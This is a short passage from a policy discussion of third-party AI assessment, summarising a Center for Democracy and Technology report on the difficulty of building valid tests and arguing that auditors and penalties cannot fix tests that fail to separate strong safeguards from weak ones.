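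Its companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. They also have to guess how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they would arise. Independent auditors and strict penalties don't solve these problems. If a test cannot separate strong safeguards from weak ones, an auditor who applies it faithfully will reject some developers with strong safeguards and approve some with weak ones, and a larger penalty for failing will only make these mistakes do more harm.
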